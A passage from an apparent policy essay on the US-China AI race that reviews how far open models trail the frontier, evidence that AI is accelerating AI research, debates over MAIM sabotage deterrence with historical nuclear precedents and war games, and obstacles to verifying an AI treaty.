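The private tests probably measure real ability better, because companies can train on public questions, even unintentionally. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also reported a substantial gap, with the best American model it tested solving over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. It also found that an American model could match DeepSeek's performance for 35% less money on average, so DeepSeek was not always cheaper to use. The center is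 part of a government that wants American AI to win, but it tested the models itself.

It's hard to say whether the gap is growing. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around R1, but *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal page using a different index, finds that it peaked at almost 10 months with V3 and later shrank to 2–3.5 months. Both could be roughly right. V3 came out only a month before R1 but was not a reasoning model, so the gap appears to shrink if measured from V3 and grow if measured from R1. Epoch AI's average has risen from three months to four, which is too small a change to base a strategy on.

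Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its best models private, so these figures may understate China's position. Raschka finds that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, about three months further back than Kimi. Amazon may care less about leading, but it has no trouble buying chips, so the comparison shows that chips alone don't determine who is ahead.

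The lead-based account predicted that the US lead would widen, but released models don't clearly show this. Amodei's forecast assumed well-enforced export controls, however, and Washington has loosened them since he made it, so he could still be right about what strict controls would have done. For now, the United States has nothing close to a two-year lead in the models that outsiders can test.

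### Models that nobody outside has tested

Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it and a Chinese company waits only one, a three-month gap between releases means the real gap is five months. If the Chinese company waited longer than the American one, the real gap would be smaller than the gap between releases. OpenAI has disclosed an internal model whose first stage of training went better than that of its best released model, but little is known about Chinese companies' unreleased models.

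A company can use its best model for research long before selling access to it. The public comparison shows what a competitor can use today, but a government worried about a sudden jump would want to know what is running inside the laboratories.

### When AI does the research

Someone in the AI-risk community can accept all these measurements and reply that they date from a period when people still did most AI research. If AI speeds up research, a lead of a few months could become much more valuable.

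Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate how automated they were. The 26% therefore depends on a Claude model's rating of Claude's work, though the rise since February is too large for small rating errors to explain.

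The share of work AI does also differs from how much it speeds the work up. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only 1.35 times faster, while at 90% it would go ten times faster. Claude already collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the measured work, so the actual gain could be above 1.35, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

The research organisation METR tried to measure the speed itself by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Different analyses of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other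 companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so readers can't check much of this.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposed a different cause for the acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, and AI assistance may have played a smaller part. If so, the acceleration is a case of fast following. METR's researchers also thought other factors mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, so their disagreement with nostalgebraist is mainly about what has happened since.

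A much sharper change appears in OpenAI's figures on pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The usual measure of error, called loss or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) gives this number for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's own software.

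Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right answer grew by about 2% a year at first, then by 17% a year.

AI doing research may have caused the steep fall, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and gained two years of human research progress at once. If so, the fall should level off when the backlog runs out. More data points would help distinguish the two explanations, as would a similar fall at companies without a backlog.

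Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously. Loss may now be improving faster than ability. Broader indexes of ability have not broken their trend as the loss has, and METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). So the sevenfold figure doesn't mean that AI as a whole is advancing seven times faster.

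The sooner a follower also speeds up, the less an acceleration widens the leader's lead. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and doubles its pace by using AI systems as researchers. If the follower's systems become as good four months later, it stays four months behind, but that gap now equals eight months of progress at the old pace. If the follower never speeds up, after a year it is 16 months behind at the old pace. The first case looks more likely for China now, because its companies have models only a few months behind the best public ones and can use them for research.

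Chips could push the outcome towards the second case. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a country with a third as many chips could run about a third as many equally capable systems, and would also have less computing power for their experiments. Export controls would then slow China's research as well as its training runs. Amodei had this possibility in mind when he wrote that a temporary lead might become a durable one. An American company could also keep its best research model to itself, leaving competitors to do their research with older ones.

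At METR's central estimate of twice the old pace, a four-month lead equals eight months of progress at the old pace. For it to equal the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted, progress would have to be six times as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if each acceleration helps to cause the next. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that existing evidence is too thin for such forecasts and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. METR found no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration at Anthropic continuing over the next year, though nobody has yet measured overall progress at close to six times the old pace.

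## Would the threat of sabotage deter?

If AI soon does most AI research, a state a few months behind may not want to wait and see whether it can catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a state to threaten sabotage and the leader to hold back as a result. Between March and August 2025, critics at RAND, MIRI and elsewhere disputed almost every step of this argument. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that September, answering some critics much more convincingly than others.

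### When sabotage costs no more than stopping

A threat deters a state only if defying it looks worse than giving in. On 13 March 2025, Rehman and colleagues objected that MAIM might not meet this condition, because a state that gives in loses its AI project, while a state that refuses loses it only if the sabotage succeeds.

A hypothetical example shows when the objection holds. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10, and never starting is worth 0. If sabotage works 80% of the time, the state has a 20% chance of gaining 100, so racing is worth 20 minus 10, or 10 on average. That is more than 0, so the state races even though it will probably fail.

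| Illustrative case | Average payoff from racing | Payoff from stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage works 80% of the time | 10 | 0 |
| Sabotage works 95% of the time | −5 | 0 |
| Sabotage works 80% of the time, and a further penalty of 20 follows when it does | −6 | 0 |
| Sabotage works 80% of the time, but the state has already spent the 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Sabotage works 95% of the time, but the state has already spent the 10 | 5 | 0 |

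For a state that hasn't yet spent anything, racing is not worthwhile if sabotage works more than 90% of the time. If sabotage works 80% of the time, a penalty above 12.5 is enough to deter it. But a state that has already paid for its data centres can't recover the money by stopping, so it keeps racing even if sabotage works 95% of the time. Rivals may often face such a state, because a large project is easiest to notice once the buildings are up.

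A month later, David Abecassis argued in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they could spot interference and go back to a copy saved before it began. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If a state makes three attempts, each with a 20% chance of getting past the saboteurs, it has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once.

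Abecassis also thinks leaders are hard to deter because they may believe that the loser of the race faces subjugation. Suppose a state values stopping at −20 rather than 0 because it expects its rival to cheat. It will then race even if sabotage works 95% of the time, since it values racing at −5.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to race whatever the consequences. The state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, leaving less for research. If rivals mainly attacked attempts at an intelligence recursion, developers would have reason to choose less risky methods. And a state that kept fortifying its project after several warnings would reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would go that far if it foresaw such a response.

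These are good reasons to think that sabotage would slow a race, but the RAND objection was that the threat of sabotage might not prevent one. States could strengthen the threat by putting something besides the AI project at risk, as in the third row of the table, and Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this at the top of their escalation ladder. MAIM would then be partly a strategy of punishment, which Abecassis notes is usually more escalatory than denial. So the objection applies to a threat against the AI project alone, and a threat strong enough to avoid it is more likely to start a war.

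Delay may be worth more than Abecassis allows, though. The best Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, so a six-month delay might be enough for China to catch up. One reader, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, similarly argued that a state is in danger when the gap between it and its rival is large, regardless of their absolute capabilities. On that view, stealing a rival's model is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap.

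Delaney later added, in the IAPS review of the debate, that China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely say that it had. The Pentagon might then be afraid to use the model in weapons. Methods like these could stop one country from dominating the other, but they wouldn't stop both from reaching superintelligence and losing control of it.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

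RAND's strategists also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that a state which sabotages it is defending itself. This is a fair moral defence if the project is a bid for dominance. But a government building AI for medicine and growth would regard the same sabotage as an unprovoked attack, and the risk of retaliation depends on how the victim sees it. The saboteur's legal case is also weak. Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually isn't.

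Some writers also doubt that a state could do enough damage. Mazarr, restating the RAND case, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, who advise on AI policy at IAPS, add that developers can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja's point about huge data centres and a fragile supply of chips answers this objection well for the near future, because a saboteur may not have to hit hundreds of targets if one project uses a handful of very large sites. The answer weakens if companies learn to train their best models across many smaller sites, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to preserve their vulnerability on purpose.

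Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that a state can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Washington could commit itself in advance to massive retaliation for an attack on its AI projects. China's leaders might then accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war.

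Another invented example shows how close the choice could be. Suppose China would lose 100 points if the United States built a superintelligence, and the United States has a 50% chance of building one. If China waits, it loses 50 points on average. Sabotage would cut the American chance to 10%, but would also bring a 10% risk of a war in which China loses 300 points. China's average loss would then be 10 plus 30, or 40, so sabotage is slightly better than waiting. If the risk of war is 20%, the average loss from sabotage rises to 70, and China should wait.

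Hendrycks and Khoja think states can avoid this problem by starting small. Intelligence agencies and military hackers routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and a minor act of sabotage is unlikely to start a war. If it fails, the saboteur can do something more serious, and by then the victim has reason to believe the threat. This reply works well for milder actions but is less convincing for missile strikes, which many leaders would still be afraid to order after a year of cyberattacks.

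Wildeford and Delaney objected that it might be impossible to tell who was behind a covert attack. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM can work without attribution, and anonymity even protects the saboteur from retaliation. But they also want small acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If engineers blame a fault on a bad batch of cables, they have received no warning. Beijing could privately admit to the sabotage, but it would then lose the protection of anonymity.

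Mueller thinks attacks subtle enough to conceal may also be too limited to achieve much. Stopping a national project for a year would probably take many coordinated attacks, and there would be few suspects. The sabotage that states are most willing to carry out is therefore likely to be the least effective, so the reply does not resolve the critics' doubts about reliability.

### Watching a rival's progress

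A state also has to know when to act. In August 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that neither the United States nor China could watch the other well enough. In one of his examples, American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project. In another, the spies miss a powerful new design for AI models, and China reaches superintelligence without interference.

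Satellites can find data centres, and customs records can help trace chips, but a better algorithm leaves no such evidence. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. The United States alone has at least a dozen laboratories working on advanced models, many with several sites, and China's are harder for foreigners to penetrate. China might also spread false information to make its progress look slower. If it caught American spies inside a laboratory, it could not tell whether they were there to check on the project or to steal from it.

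Even a good intelligence service could raise mostly false alarms, because real attempts at a recursion would be rare. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of starting one in a given year, and the service detects 90% of real attempts but also raises an alarm in 10% of the years without an attempt. It would raise a correct alarm in 4.5% of years and a false one in 9.5%, so about two in three alarms would be false. The service could demand more evidence before raising an alarm, but then it would miss more real attempts.

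Arnold worries that each side would know all this about the other. A government that expects its rival to attack on weak evidence has a reason to attack first. Critics at RAND had described the same danger in March as a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They add that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would reduce the uncertainty. Abecassis had already pointed out that this proposal is circular, because a state needs good information to make a credible threat but needs the threat to get the inspections that would provide the information. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can see, such as ordinary data centres or other industries. But governments usually resist blackmail, and they would have good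 reason to hide their most important work from inspectors they had been forced to admit.

States might still accept inspections because they fear each other's mistakes. If China knows that American intelligence is unreliable, it gains from proving that its new data centre runs only a cloud service. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is stronger on this point than Abecassis's circle suggests, but it works only for a state with nothing to hide. Until inspections exist, Arnold's objection mostly stands. If a state acted on a false alarm, corrupting a training run for a week would do little harm, but firing missiles could start a war.

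### Red lines and speed

Abecassis tested MAIM against a standard account of deterrence that Mazarr helped set out. There must be a red line that the rival has to cross to take the forbidden step, and both sides must be able to understand the line and see when someone crosses it. The state making the threat needs the means and the will to act. The harm it inflicts must outweigh what the rival would gain, and the rival must care about being harmed. American policy on Taiwan meets most of these conditions even though Washington is deliberately vague about its response, because everyone would recognise an invasion.

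A recursion is harder to recognise. Abecassis expects AI to take over research gradually, so a country could move towards full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Developers can't avoid the danger by working only on useful products either, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too. Its abilities may also grow in ways its developers didn't foresee when engineers give it new tools after training.

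Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits this description. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development but doing none of the measured work entirely on its own, so Anthropic had not crossed a line drawn at full autonomy. A foreign government might find it very hard to tell whether the figure was 26% or 90%, and it would have to decide how close to 100% it would let the figure get.

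Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require exact red lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but haven't said how devastating it would have to be. Even so, no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Russia can't be sure what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and this uncertainty makes it more careful. Mueller, who has doubts about MAIM, agrees that vagueness has advantages, since a rival that knows exactly where a line is can safely go right up to it.

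This is one of the better replies. The critics are wrong if they think MAIM can't work at all without a precise threshold. Still, a pilot can find out where foreign airspace begins, while a company that automates a little more research each month may not know when its work begins to frighten Beijing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments keep talking about which developments they would treat as dangerous. That would help, though companies make many of the relevant decisions and may not tell their own governments what they're doing.

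Abecassis also argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months to years. So far AI has sped up its own development over months, which favours their view, but the last stage could be much faster. Suppose a rival needs a month to confirm that a recursion has begun and two weeks for each rung of the ladder. If the recursion takes a year, the rival has time for every warning the strategy calls for, but if it takes six weeks, the rival has time for only one response and would have to choose something drastic.

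The threat might even encourage a state to hurry. Mazarr points out that if a state reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks, it can prevent the attack. A project that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to make its last stage as short and secret as possible. Hendrycks and Khoja don't fully answer this. Their best reply is to set earlier red lines with the help of inspections, which would give rivals more time.

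Abecassis would set the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of them. Chip factories and big data centres are easier to observe than what people use them for, and a state that destroyed one would probably still have years to spare. But everyone would lose some of the harmless benefits of advanced AI. MIRI's later draft treaty follows this approach by requiring members to put all but small clusters of chips into monitored facilities.

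### What past attacks and war games suggest

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, offers a framework for judging when the race might lead states to attack. Jack Clark, discussing the research in Import AI, gave the short answer that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This puts government advisers in a difficult position, because leaders need to understand what AI might do in order to prepare for it, but that understanding might also lead them to bomb another country's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja expect officials to become more alert to the danger, which would make the threat of sabotage more credible and a preventive war more likely.

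Mueller, citing Burdette and Demelash, adds that the leading state might be the one that attacks. A country that had just built AGI could attack its competitors to protect its monopoly. MAIM is mostly about restraining a leader, and it offers less to a country that the leader has decided to attack.

The nearest historical cases are attacks on nuclear programmes, where states have used most of the methods on the MAIM ladder:

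- **Iraq, 1981.** Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor. Iraq couldn't retaliate effectively, but it then put far more resources into a secret programme to enrich uranium.
- **Syria, 2007.** Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in the desert. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild it.
- **Iran, 2010 to 2026.** After Stuxnet and the assassination of several scientists, Iran continued to enrich uranium. Israel and the United States bombed its facilities in June 2025, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were in open conflict again.
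- **China, 1963–1964.** American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, but did not do so.
- **North Korea, 1994.** The Clinton administration considered bombing a reactor but feared a war that would devastate South Korea.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran, but the comparison supports their critics at least as well. The threat of attack didn't deter Iran, which kept enriching uranium for two decades, and the attacks delayed its programme but involved repeated fighting. The countries whose nuclear programmes Israel and the United States bombed were also much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. In 1943 the Allies sabotaged and bombed the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear programme with heavy water, but they were already at war with Germany. Since the Second World War, no state has bombed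 a great power's nuclear programme to stop it from growing.

These cases probably understate how well threats work, because they leave out governments that quietly decided not to start a nuclear programme. A leader who thought a superintelligence could permanently disarm their country would also have more to fear than Kennedy or Johnson did from the first Chinese bomb. Even so, the record better supports the view that sabotage can delay a weaker state than the view that threatening sabotage can restrain a stronger one.

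Hendrycks and Khoja also expect that attacks on data centres will come to seem more acceptable. Some evidence supports this. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The analyst Jacob Stokes has since suggested that if China seemed about to reach AGI first, Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres involved. But Iran attacked during a war that had other causes, and its targets were in countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

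War games let researchers study rivals that are more evenly matched. In Intelligence Rising, players typically form four teams that represent governments and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that think they are falling behind sometimes attack to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say they have grown more worried about this over time. They have also found that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI without stopping it, and make relations between the players less stable.

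Abecassis has seen similar results in other games, including the one based on *AI 2027*. The United States and China commonly sabotage each other in secret, and both continue development more slowly. In the games Abecassis had encountered by April 2025, even missile strikes had not halted AI development. These results directly support the claim that sabotage delays AI development without preventing it, but they come from a small number of games whose rules build in assumptions about how easily a project can recover.

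In RAND's exercises about two rival AGI projects, Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by "AGI". The problem Abecassis identified with red lines therefore arises even among people on the same side. If American officials can't agree among themselves on what has happened in China, Beijing will have trouble predicting what would provoke them.

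CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* has the best experimental design. It describes crisis games from 2023 that the researchers ran as a randomised trial. They varied the rival's level of AI and found no observable effect on the players' strategies. Random assignment makes it easier to identify the cause of a result than in an ordinary exercise, where each group of players may have different temperaments. But the trial was about ordinary military AI, and players who are unmoved by a rival's better targeting software might react very differently to a superintelligence.

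Much of the difference between these games probably comes from their premises. Intelligence Rising is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so its players spend hours in a world where advanced AI can decide everything. They attack because they accept that premise. Real leaders may not accept it, and a game can't show how many eventually will.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller considers what a state can do when others might sabotage its AI industry. It can protect the industry, threaten the potential attacker, or reassure the attacker. The earlier example, in which China does slightly better by sabotaging an American project, shows how each option could change China's decision. The numbers are again invented.

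| What the United States does | China's cost if it waits | China's cost if it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 40 |
| Protects its project, so sabotage cuts the chance of success only to 30% | 50 | 60 |
| Threatens retaliation, so the risk of war rises to 20% | 50 | 70 |
| Reassures China, so American success would cost it 60 instead of 100 | 30 | 36 |

Protection includes shooting down missiles, keeping out hackers, hiding facilities, building decoys, and keeping spare capacity at home or in allied countries. A state pays for most of this in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Attackers can look for whatever the state has left unprotected, and if an attempt is very cheap, they may try even when they will almost certainly fail. Mueller also counts strikes on the enemy's means of attack as protection, but these would carry their own risk of war.

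Threatening retaliation could be cheaper, because the United States already has the forces it needs. The threat is most believable in response to a large attack and least believable in response to a small one whose source is uncertain. Threatening only to sabotage the attacker's own AI might not be enough, since a country that is losing the race could be happy to lose its weaker project in exchange for sabotaging the leader's stronger one. Mueller mentions that a state could also make escalation seem more likely by placing its data centres near civilians. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing them away from civilians, so that an attack on a data centre would be survivable for everyone.

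Reassurance works by making peace more attractive. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought their position would only get worse, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same about a decisive defeat in AI. Washington could offer joint development, technology exchange, or enough openness to show that it doesn't plan to subjugate anyone. Such offers have to be believable too, so they work best when the benefits continue as long as both sides behave well. Reputations change slowly, and China would probably pay more attention to an American race for superintelligence than to friendly speeches.

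Each approach can undermine another. A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also reassure rivals by leaving them easy to destroy. Sharing technology may calm a rival but may also help it attack, and the weapons that make retaliation credible can look like preparations for a first strike. Mueller therefore favours measures with few of these side effects, such as getting better at tracing attacks and keeping spare capacity, which Frelinger and Mueller later made central to AGI Rideout. He also wants the United States to talk to China about common risks and to avoid exaggerating how much AGI would add to its power.

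All three approaches would weaken MAIM if they worked, because they make sabotage less likely. Good protection or credible threats of retaliation would let a state race with less fear of interference, whereas reassurance would require it to show some restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to leave data centres exposed, which is a form of reassurance. Mueller notes that this would be difficult for the United States, whose AI industry is large and mostly privately owned, with a lot of spare capacity.

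China might prefer spying on American AI laboratories to sabotaging them. Mueller thinks it could be content to let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, copy them, and then try to make better use of them. The short gap between the two countries' released models makes this plausible. If Mueller is right, MAIM would lack a state willing to carry out the sabotage unless the American lead began to grow.

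### Which dangers belong to any race

Hendrycks and Khoja's general reply is that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence. Their examples are RAND's warning about attacks based on bad intelligence and Arnold's about sudden breakthroughs. States would be just as badly informed if nobody had proposed MAIM, and frightened leaders might attack anyway. Root's game-theoretic model supports this. In its simplest version, both states choose sabotage without any agreed doctrine. Adding the possibility of decisive new weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable.

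The reply is right about where these dangers come from, but a policy can still make them worse. A fair test compares two races in which both governments have equally poor information. In one, they have announced that they'll sabotage any project that looks like a recursion, and have left their data centres exposed. In the other, they have promised not to attack and have protected their data centres, as Mazarr recommends. A false alarm in the second race would probably lead to more spying and more spending on AI, but in the first, officials would already have a plan for sabotage, an easy target and a public commitment to act.

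Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the promise in the second race would last only until someone was frightened enough to break it, and that escalating through small, familiar steps would then be better than a sudden, improvised attack. This argument is strong if states are going to attack anyway, but much weaker if they would usually hold back. Since the Second World War, great powers have held back from bombing one another's nuclear programmes.

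Other objections apply only to MAIM. RAND argues that a state may lose no more by defying the threat than by obeying it, and Abecassis argues that sabotage only causes a delay. Both objections concern whether the strategy achieves its purpose. A race would be dangerous without MAIM, but that doesn't show that MAIM would prevent one.

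## Would rival great powers accept and keep a treaty?

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to restrain one another with threats, partly because promises between rivals are hard to trust. A treaty depends on such promises, backed by inspections. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a halt to progress towards superintelligence, and Amodei hopes that democracies can eventually coordinate a slower pace with authoritarian states. Realists doubt that the United States or China would sign a meaningful agreement or keep it for long.

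### Why realists expect a treaty to fail

No court can force a great power to keep a treaty. If China broke an AI treaty, the United States could protest, impose sanctions or withdraw. Inspections are therefore of little use unless other members are willing to act on the findings. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the realist case at length in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Their example is the Treaty of Versailles, which the other signatories knew Germany was breaking but lacked the political will to enforce.

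A treaty that everyone obeyed could still help one side more. Suppose the United States would gain 5 from an AI treaty and China would gain 8. A government that cared only about its own gain would sign, but realists think governments also worry about what a rival might do with a larger gain. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed a treaty's value to a state as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its rival's, and *k* is how much the state minds falling behind. In this example the treaty is worth 5 − 3*k* to the United States, which should refuse if *k* is above about 1.7. *k* is probably high between countries that might go to war.

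Countries are more tempted to cheat when they could gain more from it and hide it for longer. If inspectors need six months to discover a secret project, the cheater gains six months of progress. That might not matter much today, when Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. But if AI made research ten times faster, the cheater would gain the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace in the same six months. A treaty would therefore be easier to keep before an intelligence explosion than during one.

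Dodge and Hochberg think only China would cheat, because American courts would hold American companies to the treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They point to the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms control agreements. The most alarming case is probably the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed while secretly building an enormous biological weapons programme. That treaty had no inspections, so the Soviet violation is better evidence against trusting a rival's word than against treaties in general.

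Finally, the side that is behind might use negotiations to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg say China lags in advanced models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. They interpret its 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write the rules and gain access to technology. They would rather the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise, and develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control of these inputs will lose half its effect in five to ten years, so their strategy also gains limited time, and they expect China to keep racing throughout.

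### Why AI is harder to inspect than uranium

Most of these objections also apply to missiles, yet the superpowers signed several missile treaties. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI might be different. They argue that two features of a technology determine whether states can control it.

Two features of a technology affect how hard it is to control by treaty. The first is whether outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. A bomber doesn't look like an airliner, so a country can count its rival's bombers by satellite. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely. The second is how widely a country uses the technology. Close inspection is tolerable if the technology is confined to a few facilities, but if it runs through the whole economy and the armed forces, inspectors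 will learn secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two problems the "dead zone" for arms control.

They place AI firmly inside it. In Dodge and Hochberg's example, one model writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps design proteins in the evening. To check that a country wasn't using such a model for war, inspectors might need to see the model's algorithms and training data, and how the armed forces planned to use it.

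Uranium enrichment is a useful comparison. The same centrifuges can produce fuel for power stations, which is usually 3–5% uranium-235, or material for bombs, which is about 90%. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can measure the difference, and they learn very little about a country's tanks or aircraft by visiting an enrichment plant.

| | Enriching uranium | Training advanced AI |
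|---|---|---|
| What serves both civilian and military purposes | Centrifuges | Chips and models |
| What inspectors could measure | The share of uranium-235 | The computing power a training run used |
| Whether the measurement keeps its meaning | Yes, because the physics of a bomb doesn't change | Less each year, because algorithms improve |
| What else an inspection might reveal | Little about other weapons | Commercial secrets and military plans |

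IAEA inspections didn't stop Iran from enriching uranium. But Vaynman and Volpe point out that Iran found it much harder to hide its work because it had accepted inspections before it began to pursue a weapon. They still reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI" because they think no state would accept the exposure that inspections would bring.

MIRI's draft treaty avoids the first of their two problems. It caps all large training runs, so nobody has to tell civilian models from military ones. But this means members give up much more, including medical and economic benefits that larger models might bring. The treaty also doesn't fully solve the second problem, since inspectors still have to find out what the chips in a data centre are doing.

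### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe would try to keep weapons that use AI recognisable instead of trying to control AI itself. Governments have made technologies easier to tell apart before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s their armed forces had moved missiles into hardened underground silos, while their space agencies kept launching liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground. This made the two easy to distinguish, though nobody did it to help arms control.

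Vaynman and Volpe prefer a cartel to a deal between Washington and Beijing alone because other governments and private companies also matter. A small group of leading states and companies could agree on standards for military AI. The standards might require systems to carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips and isolated networks, and reach decisions in steps that an auditor could follow. Members would audit one another and refuse to supply military AI to countries that ignored the rules. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports and kept sensitive technology from India until 2008.

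They think companies would join out of self-interest, as others have:

- Wood with a certificate from the Forest Stewardship Council sells at a higher price, and major retailers insist on it.
- American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.
- Diamond companies benefit from the Kimberley Process, in which governments use their customs services to keep out diamonds that fund wars.

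The proposal to mark military systems is plausible for drones or warships, which outsiders can see and inspectors can examine. It looks weaker for AI models, because a state could hide a military model by leaving off the mark. Inspectors would then have to search the state's civilian models, which Vaynman and Volpe say states won't allow.

The cartel also wouldn't slow AI down, and it would do little about a civilian model that escaped from a company. Vaynman and Volpe make more modest assumptions than most people who want a treaty. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time, and they say a cartel can work only if nobody can keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from it. They accept that if a short lead in AI were decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, the incentive to cheat might be too strong for any agreement.

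### Counting chips

The best reply to these doubts is that training an advanced model takes a lot of hardware, which is harder to hide than an algorithm that can fit on a memory stick. The best AI chips come from a few companies, cost tens of thousands of dollars each and fill buildings that satellites can find. Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors suggested in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that developers measure precisely how much computing power a project uses, so that outsiders could check their claims about it.

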